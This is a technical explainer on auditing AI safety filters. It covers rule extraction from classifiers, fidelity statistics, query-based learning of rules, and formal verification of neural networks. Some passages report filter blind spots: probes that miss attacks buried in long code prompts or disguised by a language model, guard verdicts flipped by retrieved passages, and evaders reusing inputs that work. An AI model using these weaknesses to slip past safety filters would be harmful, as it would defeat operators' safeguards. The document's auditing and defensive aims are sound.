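The scorecard gives each variable a positive or negative weight, then sums the weights of the variables that are on, plus a constant. In a two-way task, the sign of the total determines the answer. A scorecard can balance many weak signals, which a five-literal rule can't do, but it doesn't break down into separate rules.

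### How closely the rules matched

The developers compared both kinds of rule with a scorecard that used 16 ordinary words. They chose and weighted the words the same way as the internal variables. The table shows fidelity on new texts.

| Task | Always the same answer | 16 words | Boolean rule | 16-variable scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
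| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| HateXplain | 47.7% | 65.3% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Voice commands, 3 types | 33.3% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Voice commands, 7 types | 14.0% | 81.7% | 86.5% | 86.3% |

Over the first six tasks, which each have two possible answers, the scorecard's fidelity averaged 88.8%, compared with 76.7% for a single internal variable and 71.7% for 16 words.

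Toxicity is the closest of these six tasks to a safety filter, and it is where internal variables have the largest advantage over words. The Boolean rule reached 89.5% with at most five literals, within a point of the scorecard. The 16 words did little better than always giving the same answer. Even the best pair of frequent words, found by exhaustive search, matched only 55.3% of decisions on the texts used for the search, while the best pair of internal variables matched 90.5%. No two predicates of either kind could do much better.

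The results for sarcasm and HateXplain are much weaker. On sarcasm, the scorecard disagreed with the classifier on a quarter of the headlines, and increasing the number of variables to 64 raised fidelity only to 82.8%. HateXplain involves separating hate speech, offensive language and ordinary posts, which is a finer distinction than toxicity. There the scorecard did less than a point better than the 16 words, and the Boolean rules did two points better. The source classifier was only 62.2% accurate on this task, and its decisions may have been too irregular for a short summary. Safety filters often have to separate neighbouring categories of harm, so the HateXplain result may be a better guide than the toxicity result to what an auditor would face.

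The pattern held for other classifiers. On four of the tasks, the developers repeated the test with six models from four families, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The scorecards reached between 77.3% and 95.3%, at least 11.5 points above words in every case. For toxicity, the range was 85.0% to 92.0%. These test sets had equal numbers of examples in each class, unlike the traffic a deployed filter receives.

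Other readouts gave slightly higher fidelity. Converting the middle layers directly, without the Jacobian correction, averaged 90.8% over four tasks, compared with 89.9% for the lens. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to split activity into separate directions, averaged 91.7%. But only 24 of the 64 variables from direct conversion were complete English words, and the rest were fragments such as "lessly" or tokens in other scripts. With the lens, 63 of 64 were English words. Developers can also build filters from sparse autoencoder features, but these have no names. The developers therefore accepted slightly lower fidelity in exchange for readable predicates, whose usefulness to the auditor depends on what their names mean.

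### When "hate" does not mean hate

A J-Miner variable called "hate" can be on even when that word isn't in the text. In one comment, the lens returned "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting these two words turned off that variable and three others, and changed both the classifier's output and the rule's from toxic to non-toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" instead changed neither output.

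On the toxicity task, the text contained a variable's name on only 1.5% of the occasions when that variable was on. The scorecard's fidelity fell to 45.8% when the developers refitted it using only those occasions, but was 90.7% when they used only the others. Almost all the information is therefore in activity that a reader can't check against the text.

The names can also be misleading. For "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the lens returned "amazing" at "soooo", probably because both express emphasis. The scorecard still gave the right answer because "bad" and "worse" outweighed "amazing". A negated literal is just as easy to misread. NOT hate means only that "hate" was missing from the top three readouts at every position, so the text could still be hateful.

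To test whether the variables matter to the classifier, the developers found the variable with the largest weight in each decision and deleted the words where the lens had detected it. On average over the six two-way tasks, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction in about 61% of eligible texts, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of random words. The variables are connected to what the classifier uses, but an auditor who relied on them to predict the effect of an edit would often be wrong. A deletion can also change several variables at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of one.

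The rules may also be circular. J-Miner excludes "toxic" from the toxicity variables, but "hate" could still reflect a verdict the classifier has partly formed. A rule that predicts a toxic verdict when the classifier's activity suggests "hate" would then explain very little. One result is evidence against the simplest version of this concern. With readouts from layer 14 alone, the scorecard reached 89.0%, while the classifier's verdict, read directly at that layer from the position where it gives its answer, matched its final verdict only 55.8% of the time. A partial verdict could still be present at other positions.

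### The classifier's own mistakes

On the six two-way tasks, the source classifiers got 281 of the 3,300 test texts wrong. J-Miner's scorecards gave the same wrong answer on 186 of these, or 66.2%. On the texts the classifiers got right, the scorecards agreed with them 90% of the time.

Much of the agreement on errors also seems to come from the variables rather than from imitating the classifier. When the developers kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the true labels, the scorecards still reproduced 179 of the 281 errors. Scorecards with weights fitted to the classifier's decisions reproduced only seven more. Word-based scorecards reproduced 143.

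For toxicity, the scorecard reproduced about 71% of the 87 errors. In an audit, the remaining 29% would include harmless comments that the classifier labels toxic and the rules label acceptable. As with NN2Rules on the car data, overall fidelity is a poor guide to how well the rules match the classifier on the decisions most likely to bring a complaint.

### Better decisions from worse variables

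J-Miner normally has to run the source classifier to determine which variables are on. The developers also trained a much smaller model, with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 variables from the text. They kept the scorecard fixed, so any change in its output came from the predicted variables.

One version of this text reader learned only to predict the variables. Another also learned to imitate the classifier's decisions. The table gives averages over the six two-way tasks. The F-score measures how well the predicted variables match those read from the classifier, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

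| Source of the variables | Fidelity | F-score for the variables |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own activity | 88.8% | Not applicable |
| Reader trained on variables | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Reader trained on variables and verdicts | 93.3% | 0.655 |

The second reader matched the classifier's decisions better but recovered its internal variables less accurately. It got about four of the 16 variables wrong in the average text, but when these mistakes changed the total score, 91% of the changes pushed it towards the classifier's decision. On the *Twilight* example, the first reader dropped "amazing" and switched on seven more negative variables. The answer was still negative, and the score supporting it was far larger.

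The ceiling applies to one particular set of predicates, so this doesn't violate it. The reader's "amazing" has the same name and weight as the original but is on for different texts, which makes it a new predicate with its own ceiling. On sarcasm, the change raised fidelity from 75.0% to 89.3%, although the F-score for the variables was only 0.363. An auditor given the second reader and its scorecard could predict the classifier's decisions well, but would have a poor account of its internal activity and could not tell that from fidelity alone.

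### Finding the fewest variables

A summary with three predicates is easier to check than one with 16, so it helps to know the smallest number that is enough. The *J-Miner* paper proves that finding this number is NP-hard by showing that any method for doing so would also solve set cover. Set cover is the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every item.

The proof turns each item into a text that the classifier blocks, and adds one text that the classifier allows. Each set becomes a variable that is on for the texts made from its items and off for the allowed text.

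- If the chosen sets include every item, the rule "block if any chosen variable is on" is always right.
- If a chosen set of variables allows a perfect rule, each blocked text must have at least one of them on. Otherwise it would have the same values as the allowed text and get the same answer.

The smallest number of variables therefore equals the smallest number of sets. The second step applies the same ceiling argument to a single pair of texts.

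J-Miner's ranking can miss the smallest set of variables that gives a perfect rule. Suppose there are six blocked texts, numbered 1 to 6, and one allowed text. Variable a is on for texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, variable b for 1, 3 and 5, and variable c for 2, 4 and 6. Variables b and c are enough for a perfect rule. But the ranking puts a first because it is on for the most blocked texts, and b and c are both still needed to cover texts 5 and 6, so the rule uses three variables instead of two.

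In practice the loss was small for pairs. The top two variables in the ranking averaged 81.1% on new texts, and the best pairs from an exhaustive search averaged 82.1%. The developers also proved that the smallest scorecards with at least 90% fidelity on the texts used for fitting have one variable for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. The proof allows for the rare variables that J-Miner discards, because a variable that is on in less than 3% of texts can raise fidelity by less than three points.

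J-Miner doesn't use MaxSAT, but MLIC's encoding could be extended to count predicates. For each predicate p, the auditor would add a variable u(p), a soft clause NOT u(p), and a hard clause NOT b(c, ℓ) OR u(p) for every rule clause c and every literal ℓ made from p. Each predicate used would add one penalty, no matter how many literals contain it.

J-Miner's tasks had between 521 and 6,550 candidates after rare ones were removed. For a two-clause rule and 2,400 texts split evenly between the decisions, the main part of the encoding would have about 1.3 million hard clauses with 521 candidates and nearly 16 million with 6,550. Limiting the choice to the 50 highest-ranked candidates would cut this to about 124,000, which a solver is more likely to handle. The solution would be optimal only for those 50, so the auditor should use the longest shortlist the solver can handle.

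## What does a high fidelity score establish?

J-Miner's scorecard for toxicity agreed with its classifier on 90.5% of new comments. Like any fidelity score, this figure is an estimate from a sample. Its value to an auditor depends partly on how many inputs the sample contains and which ones.

### A perfect score on N inputs

Suppose an auditor fixes a rule set, draws N inputs independently from a distribution D, and finds that the rules and the filter agree on all of them. Let ε be the true disagreement rate, which is one minus the fidelity. The chance of agreement on one input is 1 − ε, so the chance of agreement on all N is (1 − ε)^N. The 95% upper bound on ε is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

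(1 − ε)^N = 0.05

N · ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so the bound is about 3/N. If the true disagreement rate were above this bound, a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

With N = 3,000, the bound is 0.1%. A fidelity of at least 99.9% still allows 10,000 disagreements in 10 million requests. To reduce that number to 10, the auditor would need a perfect score on 3 million inputs.

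If the rules and the filter disagree on some inputs, the auditor can use the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound, which is the disagreement rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no more disagreements than were observed. In the running example, w AND i AND NOT n agrees with the filter on 298 of 300 inputs, or 99.3%. Two disagreements in 300 give an upper bound of 2.1%, so the auditor could claim a fidelity of at least 97.9%.

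That claim requires the auditor to settle the predicates, the rules, the distribution and any groups with separate scores before drawing the sample. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang et al., 2026) sets out similar conditions for certifying a classifier that acts only when its prediction seems reliable. A MaxSAT solver picks a rule set because it fits the sample, so a perfect score on that sample is weaker evidence than it would be for rules chosen beforehand.

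The simplest remedy is to test the rules on a fresh sample. Otherwise, the auditor can allow for the number of rule sets the solver chose from. If there were M candidates, the chance that at least one with a disagreement rate above ε fits all N inputs is at most M(1 − ε)^N. The bound on the disagreement rate is then about (3 + ln M)/N. Four predicates give 81 possible terms and at most 6,561 rule sets with two terms. The six-literal rule set's perfect score on the 300 inputs used to fit it therefore gives a bound of 3.9% instead of 1%.

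This correction gives a statistical reason to prefer short rule sets. With 40 predicates, 3,000 inputs and two terms of any length, the bound is 3.0%. Limiting the rule set to six literals reduces M, which lowers the bound to 0.9%. A fresh sample of the same size would give a bound of 0.1%.

### When the filter blocks very little

If a filter blocks 1% of traffic, a rule set with no terms has 99% fidelity, because it predicts "allow" every time and is nearly always right. At the 0.05% rate in Anthropic's trial, its fidelity would be 99.95%. An auditor therefore needs measures that treat the two decisions separately:

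- Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the rules that the filter blocks, or P(c(x) = 1 given R(x) = 1). If every rule is sound, precision is 100%.
- Recall is the share of the filter's blocks that the rules cover, or P(R(x) = 1 given c(x) = 1). If the rule set is complete, recall is 100%.

In the running example, these measures separate rule sets that have similar fidelity.

| Rule set | Fidelity | Precision | Recall |
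|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 76.0% | Undefined | 0% |
| w AND i | 90.7% | 72.0% | 100% |
| w AND i AND NOT f AND NOT n | 89.3% | 100% | 55.6% |
| w AND i AND NOT n | 99.3% | 100% | 97.2% |

The last rule misses every blocked news item framed as fiction, but it still has high scores in all three columns because there are only two such items and they barely affect overall recall. An auditor who cares about a small group like this has to calculate its recall separately.

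Instead of precision, some researchers report the true-negative rate, which is the share of inputs the filter allows for which the rules also predict "allow". Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, pair it with recall, which they call the true-positive rate. Neither rate depends on how often the filter blocks, but precision does. For example, a rule set that matches 90% of a filter's blocks and 90% of its allows has 90% precision on a test set with equal numbers of each. On traffic where the filter blocks 1% of requests, the rules would correctly predict blocks for 0.9% of requests and wrongly predict them for 9.9%. Fidelity would still be 90%, but the filter would block only about one in twelve of the requests that the rules predict it blocks.

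Estimating recall from ordinary traffic also takes many requests. At a 1% blocking rate, 3,000 random requests contain about 30 blocks. If the rules cover all 30, the 95% upper bound on the share of blocks they miss is 9.5%. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 blocked inputs, which means about 300,000 random requests at a 1% blocking rate or 6 million at 0.05%. Sampling from the operator's log of blocked requests, if the operator provides it, would take far fewer.

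To estimate precision, an auditor samples inputs that the rules cover. Priye and colleagues calculated how many examples are needed to certify that a classifier is right at least 90% of the time in each of several groups. The same calculation works for rules if the inputs each rule covers are treated as a group. The sample sizes below give each rule an 80% chance of passing, with at most a 5% chance that any rule passes wrongly.

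| Rules to certify | True precision of each rule | Covered inputs needed per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 179 |
| 50 | 95% | 450 |
| 50 | 91% | 13,407 |

The number of rules matters less than how far their precision exceeds the target. Still, testing 50 rules at 95% precision would take 22,500 covered inputs in total, so a shorter rule set takes fewer inputs to test and is easier to read.

### Size and coverage

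Adding literals usually raises fidelity, but by less and less. In the running example, the second term doubles the length of the rule set but raises fidelity by only 0.7 percentage points. When a short rule set has high fidelity, the behaviour it omits is probably rare.

Some methods are especially likely to omit rare behaviour. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, point out that many rule surrogates are built from feature values that are common across the whole dataset, so they miss less common values that mark the classifier's decision boundary in one region. Moradi and Samwald instead selected combinations of values that were strongly associated with one of the classifier's decisions, and reported explanations that were 9.3% more accurate. J-Miner drops variables that are on in fewer than 3% of texts, which caused little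 trouble on its balanced datasets. If a filter blocks 1% of traffic, the same threshold would remove every property that occurs only in blocked inputs.

Fidelity also depends on how much of the input space a surrogate has to cover. Poyiadzi and colleagues studied this mostly on artificial datasets with two features. A decision tree with seven leaves matched 92% of a classifier's decisions over the whole space. The researchers then fitted surrogates to smaller and smaller circles around a single input. Fidelity generally rose as the circles shrank, because a simple surrogate had less to describe.

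The explanation also changed with the area it covered. In one experiment with linear surrogates, the weight on the first feature was positive over a large area and negative closer to the chosen input. An auditor who summarised a filter's decisions on chemistry questions might get high fidelity but rules that get the direction of a feature's effect wrong for other subjects. A fidelity score should therefore always come with a description of the inputs it covers.

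### When the inputs change

The 3/N bound limits how often inputs from D fall where the rules and the filter disagree. It doesn't identify those inputs or predict how common they will be next month. A war might prompt many people to write fiction about current events, raising the number of blocked news items framed as fiction from 2 in 300 requests to 30 in 300. The fidelity of w AND i AND NOT n would then fall from 99.3% to 90%, although neither the rule nor the filter had changed, and it would be zero for a novelist who sends only such requests.

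If no input becomes more than k times as likely as before, the disagreement rate can rise at most k-fold. For k = 10, a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. If the new inputs include some that had no chance of appearing in the original sample, no finite k works and the bound no longer applies.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that a filter's behaviour can change greatly on new kinds of input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports tests of probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% of attacks in very long prompts filled with computer code. An auditor who had worked only with short prompts might have extracted the rule "block if the input asks for help with a cyberattack". That rule would have matched the probe's decisions on about 86% of the short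 attacks and fewer than 1% of the long ones.

Other probes were much more robust to longer prompts. The design that the team selected for further experiments missed 8.58% of short attacks and 3.03% of long ones, without training on long prompts. However, it missed 42.46% of attacks that a language model had disguised, so robustness to one kind of change did not guarantee robustness to another.

Harmless additions can also change a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Many AI systems add documents to a request this way for the model to consult. The passages changed 10.9% of the guard models' verdicts on requests on average, and 24% for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single passage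 was enough to cause most of the instability.

This lowers the maximum fidelity of any rule set whose predicates describe only the request. Such rules give a request the same verdict with or without documents, so they get one version wrong whenever the filter's verdict changes. If each request reaches the filter equally often in both versions, a change rate of 10.9% caps fidelity at about 94.5%, and Llama Guard 4's rate caps it at 88%. Adding a predicate for the presence of documents would help only where their effect is consistent.

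Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company that sells one of the filters they compared, also found large differences between datasets. Microsoft's Azure filter had an F-score of 0.773 on very long attack prompts but 0.010 on another collection of attacks, which suggests it let nearly all of the second group through. An empty rule set, which blocks nothing, would have had very high fidelity on the second group but would have missed every long prompt the filter blocked.

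Some filters do generalise well to new topics. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes an experiment that left four risk topics out of a guard model's training data. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2%. The experiment measured accuracy, and a filter that stays accurate could still stop matching the rules extracted from it. But if a filter treats a new topic much like the old ones, rules about general properties are more likely to remain valid.

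If only the mix of inputs has changed, an auditor can correct a fidelity estimate by giving more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common. Priye and colleagues tested the equivalent correction on a classifier for requests to a virtual assistant. When 30% of requests were outside the assistant's scope, the precision of the old decision policy fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new proportions restored it to 93.5%, but the classifier then acted on only 45.5% of requests.

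Reweighting cannot help when a filter starts giving different answers to the same inputs, as might happen after an operator retrains it. Small changes are hard to notice. In tests by Priye and colleagues, monitoring with up to 2,000 probes detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time. An auditor therefore needs to collect new decisions from the filter after every update, even if the traffic looks the same.

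The sampling assumption fails when users choose their inputs deliberately. Someone trying to evade a filter does not send typical requests and can reuse any input that works. Fidelity of 99.9% on ordinary traffic therefore does not limit how often the rules will disagree with the classifier on that person's requests.

### Learning rules by asking questions

An auditor who can send inputs to the filter doesn't have to wait for rare combinations to appear in traffic. Dana Angluin's theory of exact learning, which dates from the 1980s, describes what a learner can achieve by choosing its own questions. The aim is a formula that gives the right answer on every input. The learner can ask two kinds of question:

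- A membership query asks for the decision on one chosen input.
- An equivalence query proposes a complete formula. The reply is either "yes" or a counterexample, which is an input on which the formula is wrong.

In 1992, Angluin and colleagues published an efficient algorithm for Horn formulas. These are CNF formulas in which each clause has at most one literal without a NOT. The "allow" formula of the invented filter qualifies:

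(NOT w OR NOT i OR n) AND (NOT w OR NOT i OR NOT f)

The table shows one possible run of the algorithm, with its hypotheses rewritten as rules for "block". Predicates not listed in a counterexample are false.

| Proposed rules | Counterexample | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | w, i and f | Blocked |
| w AND i AND f | w and i | Blocked |
| w AND i | w, i and n | Allowed |
| w AND i AND NOT n | w, i, f and n | Blocked |
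| (w AND i AND NOT n) OR (w AND i AND f AND n) | None | |

The first counterexample becomes a rule. After the second, the algorithm broadens the rule by keeping only the predicates it shares with the counterexample, once a membership query confirms that the filter blocks an input with just those predicates. The third counterexample is an allowed input, so the algorithm adds an exception to the rule. The fourth leads to a new rule. The result has seven literals, and a simplifier can remove the final n to give the familiar six-literal rule set.

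For a Horn formula with m clauses and v predicates, the number of equivalence queries grows at most in proportion to mv, and the number of membership queries at most in proportion to m²v. Both numbers are far smaller than the 2^v queries needed to test every combination of predicate values.

### Why an auditor has no equivalence oracle

Membership queries are easy to run on a real filter, but nobody can answer the equivalence queries. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues explain in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (2023) that without an explicit formula for a network's behaviour, the only foreseeable way to check equivalence is to test every combination. A formal proof could replace this search for some small networks. In the run above, an auditor would have reached w AND i AND NOT n after three counterexamples and would have needed someone to supply the fourth.

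Blum and colleagues replaced each equivalence query with a batch of random inputs. If the network's output differed from the proposed rules' output on any input, that input became the counterexample; otherwise, the algorithm accepted the rules. They used this method to extract rules about gender and occupation from BERT language models. A template turned each combination of predicates into a sentence about a person's birth period, continent and job, and the model filled in the pronoun. The extracted rules showed occupational gender biases that earlier research had also found.

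As with TREPAN, an auditor of a safety filter would need an actual text for each membership query. Testing several texts per combination would help show whether an answer holds for the whole combination, but would require more queries.

The filter's policy may also not be a Horn formula. Suppose a filter blocks requests for weapon instructions unless they have a fictional frame or a news context. The clause is (NOT w OR NOT i OR f OR n), which has two literals without a NOT. On such a policy, the 1992 algorithm may run forever, repeatedly adding a rule and removing it. Blum and colleagues' modified version always stops but can take exponential time. They also proved that guaranteeing polynomial time would be as hard as learning arbitrary CNF formulas in polynomial time.

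### What sampling guarantees instead

With random batches, the guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) rather than exact. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final rules disagree with the filter on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the sampling distribution. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states the general result that any class of formulas a learner can identify efficiently with equivalence and membership queries is also efficiently PAC-learnable from random examples and membership queries.

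Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, worked out how large the batches have to be. The algorithm may propose several wrong formulas, and each check is another chance to accept one by mistake. They therefore limit the chance of a mistake on the i-th check to δ/2^i, so that the total stays below δ. The same calculation that gives the 3/N bound then shows that a batch of

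(i + ln(1/δ))/ε

inputs is enough. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the first check needs about 4,000 inputs and the fifth about 8,000. The five checks in the running example would need at most about 30,000 in total.

The chance of finding the missing term still depends on how the inputs are sampled. On traffic like the auditor's sample, one request in 150 would expose the term, and a batch of 300 would contain no such request about 13% of the time. If the auditor instead set each predicate by coin toss, one input in 16 would expose it, and a batch of 50 would contain no such input only 4% of the time. Adding irrelevant predicates would not change these odds, but a missed rule that depends on 20 predicates would cover only about one in a million coin-toss combinations.

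Borchmann and colleagues point out that if very few combinations satisfy the target formula, a formula that no combination satisfies already meets the PAC guarantee, much as an empty rule set has high fidelity when blocks are rare. They propose a stricter test, which starts from a random set of true predicates and checks whether the learned formula and the target imply the same further predicates.

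Stricter error limits can also require very many queries. In one experiment, Borchmann and colleagues answered the queries from a database of 101 animals, and an exact description needed at least 141 rules.

| Permitted disagreement (ε) | Rules learned | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 59,852 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 1,016,796 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 53,455,186 |

The result was not exact even after 53 million queries, because 95 rules are fewer than the minimum needed for an exact result. For a safety filter, where every query needs a text, an auditor would probably learn more from a limited number of queries by using some to estimate fidelity on real traffic and the rest to test unusual combinations. The two sets of results need separate scores, because each bound applies only to the distribution its queries were drawn from.

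## Can extracted rules be proved correct for a neural network?

Showing that the rules and the filter never disagree takes a proof covering every possible input, which sampling can't provide. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, worked out how hard such proofs are to find. Researchers had been writing extraction algorithms for about 30 years, but Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify the rules they produce.

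### What there is to prove

Wurm writes a rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where N(x) is the network's output on input x, φ is a condition on the input and ψ is a condition on the output. The rule holds if the implication is true for every x. Soundness can be written this way, with φ as one of the auditor's terms and ψ as "the filter blocks". Completeness can too, with φ as "no term in the set applies" and ψ as "the filter allows".

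The conditions can be ranges for single inputs, linear inequalities that combine several inputs, or m-of-n tests like TREPAN's. Wurm also covers monotonicity rules, such as "adding a warning sign never turns a block into an allow".

Two further properties, consistency and exhaustiveness, depend only on the rules. A set of rules is consistent if some network could satisfy all of them, and exhaustive if it permits at most one output for each input. A set of only "block" rules is always consistent, because a filter that blocks everything satisfies it. It becomes exhaustive once the auditor adds a rule allowing every input the others don't block.

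Decision sets, which have separate rules for both outcomes, need checking. For the invented weapons filter, an auditor might write:

- Block if w AND i AND NOT n, or if w AND i AND f.
- Allow if NOT w, or if NOT i, or if n AND NOT f.

These rules are consistent, because no input satisfies both a "block" rule and an "allow" rule. They are also exhaustive. Without the rule for NOT i, the set would give no decision for some inputs that name a weapon but don't ask for instructions.

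### Why checking is hard in the worst case

If a rule fails for a ReLU network, one can prove it with a short record of which neurons are active and which of the rule's inequalities hold. With those fixed, every calculation in the network is linear, so a computer can quickly check whether any input fits the record. Checking whether a rule is correct is therefore in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. There may be no short proof that a rule is correct, because such a proof has to exclude every possible record. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns of active and inactive neurons.

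Wurm proved that checking a rule is co-NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in the class. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can check every rule on every network in polynomial time. The proof shows that a fast rule checker could also solve 3SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three literals. It turns a formula into a network whose inputs range from 0 (false) to 1 (true):

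1. Build a clamp from ReLUs: clamp(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)). It leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and moves any other number to the nearer end.
2. For each variable x, compute clamp(2x − 1) for the literal x and clamp(1 − 2x) for NOT x. At most one of them is above zero.
3. For each clause, add up the values of its literals and clamp the sum.
4. With q clauses, output ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)).

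The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". An assignment that satisfies the formula gives every clause the value 1, so the output is 1 and the rule fails. If no assignment satisfies the formula, every input gives at least one clause the value 0. The sum is then at most q − 1, so the output is always 0 and the rule holds.

The formula w AND i AND (f OR NOT n) has three clauses. When w and i are true and f and n are false, the clause values add up to 3 and the output is 3 − 2 = 1, so the rule fails. Adding the clauses n and NOT f makes the formula unsatisfiable. The five clause values then never add up to more than 4, so the rule holds.

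The rule's condition in this proof is about as simple as possible, so all the difficulty comes from the network. A rule shortened with a MaxSAT solver can therefore still be hard to verify. In Wurm's proof for Boolean networks, whose neurons are either on or off, the difficulty comes from the rule instead. The rule has a formula as its condition and something impossible as its conclusion, so it holds only if nothing satisfies the formula, whatever the network does.

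Consistency and exhaustiveness are at least as hard to check. To use consistency to test whether a formula is ever true, Wurm writes rules that require the output to be 0 everywhere and also to equal the formula's value on every true-or-false assignment. These rules are consistent only if the formula is never true. For exhaustiveness, the rules require 0 wherever the formula is false and leave the output unrestricted elsewhere, so they determine every output only if the formula is never true. Monotonicity rules are a trivial exception because a network with constant output satisfies all of them, which makes them always consistent and never exhaustive.

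Consistency is easier to check when the decision set is made of terms. A "block" term and an "allow" term can't both apply if one contains a literal and the other contains its negation, so the auditor only has to compare the terms in pairs. Exhaustiveness remains hard to check because the auditor has to consider all the terms together to see whether they cover every combination of input values.

Wurm also proved a limit on rules about numerical outputs. If a ReLU network's score varies at all, no finite set of rules about ranges, linear inequalities or m-of-n tests can determine it completely, because the same rules will also hold for a slightly different network. The argument relies on the score changing continuously, so it doesn't apply to a filter's block-or-allow decision. The inputs that score above a ReLU filter's threshold form a finite number of flat-sided regions, and linear inequalities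 can describe each one exactly, though there may be far too many regions to list.

### What verifiers can handle

SAT is also hard in the worst case, yet solvers can handle many large practical formulas. Neural network verifiers have improved in a similar way. The leading ones calculate upper and lower limits on each neuron's value across a region of inputs. If the lower limit on the filter's score is above the threshold, the filter blocks every input in the region. If the limits are too loose to determine the result, the verifier divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

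Developers compare these programs in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 results, in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, cover 13 programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems differ greatly in network size and in how much of the input space a proof has to cover:

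| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state within fixed bounds |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | A box around variants of one sentence |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight conditions |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Changes to one record, or if-then rules about ranges |
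| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to one image |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changes to some or all pixels of one image |

The benchmark on aircraft parts includes rules much like an auditor's, which require the output to stay within a range whenever certain inputs stay within theirs. But in the benchmark whose proofs cover every state, the networks have at most six inputs and 4,000 parameters, and the largest network in any of the benchmarks is tested only on changes to single images. Proving a rule about a safety filter requires similarly wide coverage of inputs, on a network closer in size to the largest one. Even for a small filter like Reflection AI's probe, a proof about which texts it blocks would also have to cover the language model whose activations it takes as input.

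Another benchmark resembles Wurm's reduction. It turns 100 random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, so the correct answers are known in advance. Such checks are necessary because verifiers contain bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or omitted a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN made one such error, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94. Ladner and colleagues list a long-term goal of having verifiers output proofs that other programs can check. For now, an auditor who relies on a proof also has to trust the program that found it.

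### Transformers

Most guard models are transformers, which are harder to verify than simpler networks of the same size. A transformer's attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 1. Their product is at most q and at most k, so a verifier can use either as a linear upper limit. But if both numbers are 0.5, the product is 0.25 and each limit gives 0.5. The next layer starts from these loose limits, so the error can grow with depth until the verifier can no longer prove anything.

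Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two limits into (1 − α)q + αk and adjust α for each product, much as one would train a network. They tested the method on ten sentiment classifiers with one to six layers. Each task was to find how far one word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, could move without changing the verdict on one sentence. The method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. For the six-layer model trained on film reviews, it averaged 973.5 seconds per task, compared with 11.4 for the earlier method.

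Attention also uses softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one, so changing one token's score affects the weights of all the others. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found a fast way to calculate the tightest limit on a weighted sum of softmax outputs given only a range for each score. On a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of images with a proof from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same size of change to the image, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. They also note that exact verification methods do not scale to ordinary softmax attention.

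In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) examined the more basic question of whether any input makes a given transformer accept. One of their examples is a spam filter, where an analyst wants to know which combinations of warning signs guarantee a spam verdict. To check a combination, the analyst must determine whether any message with all of those signs gets through, which is the same as checking a rule for soundness.

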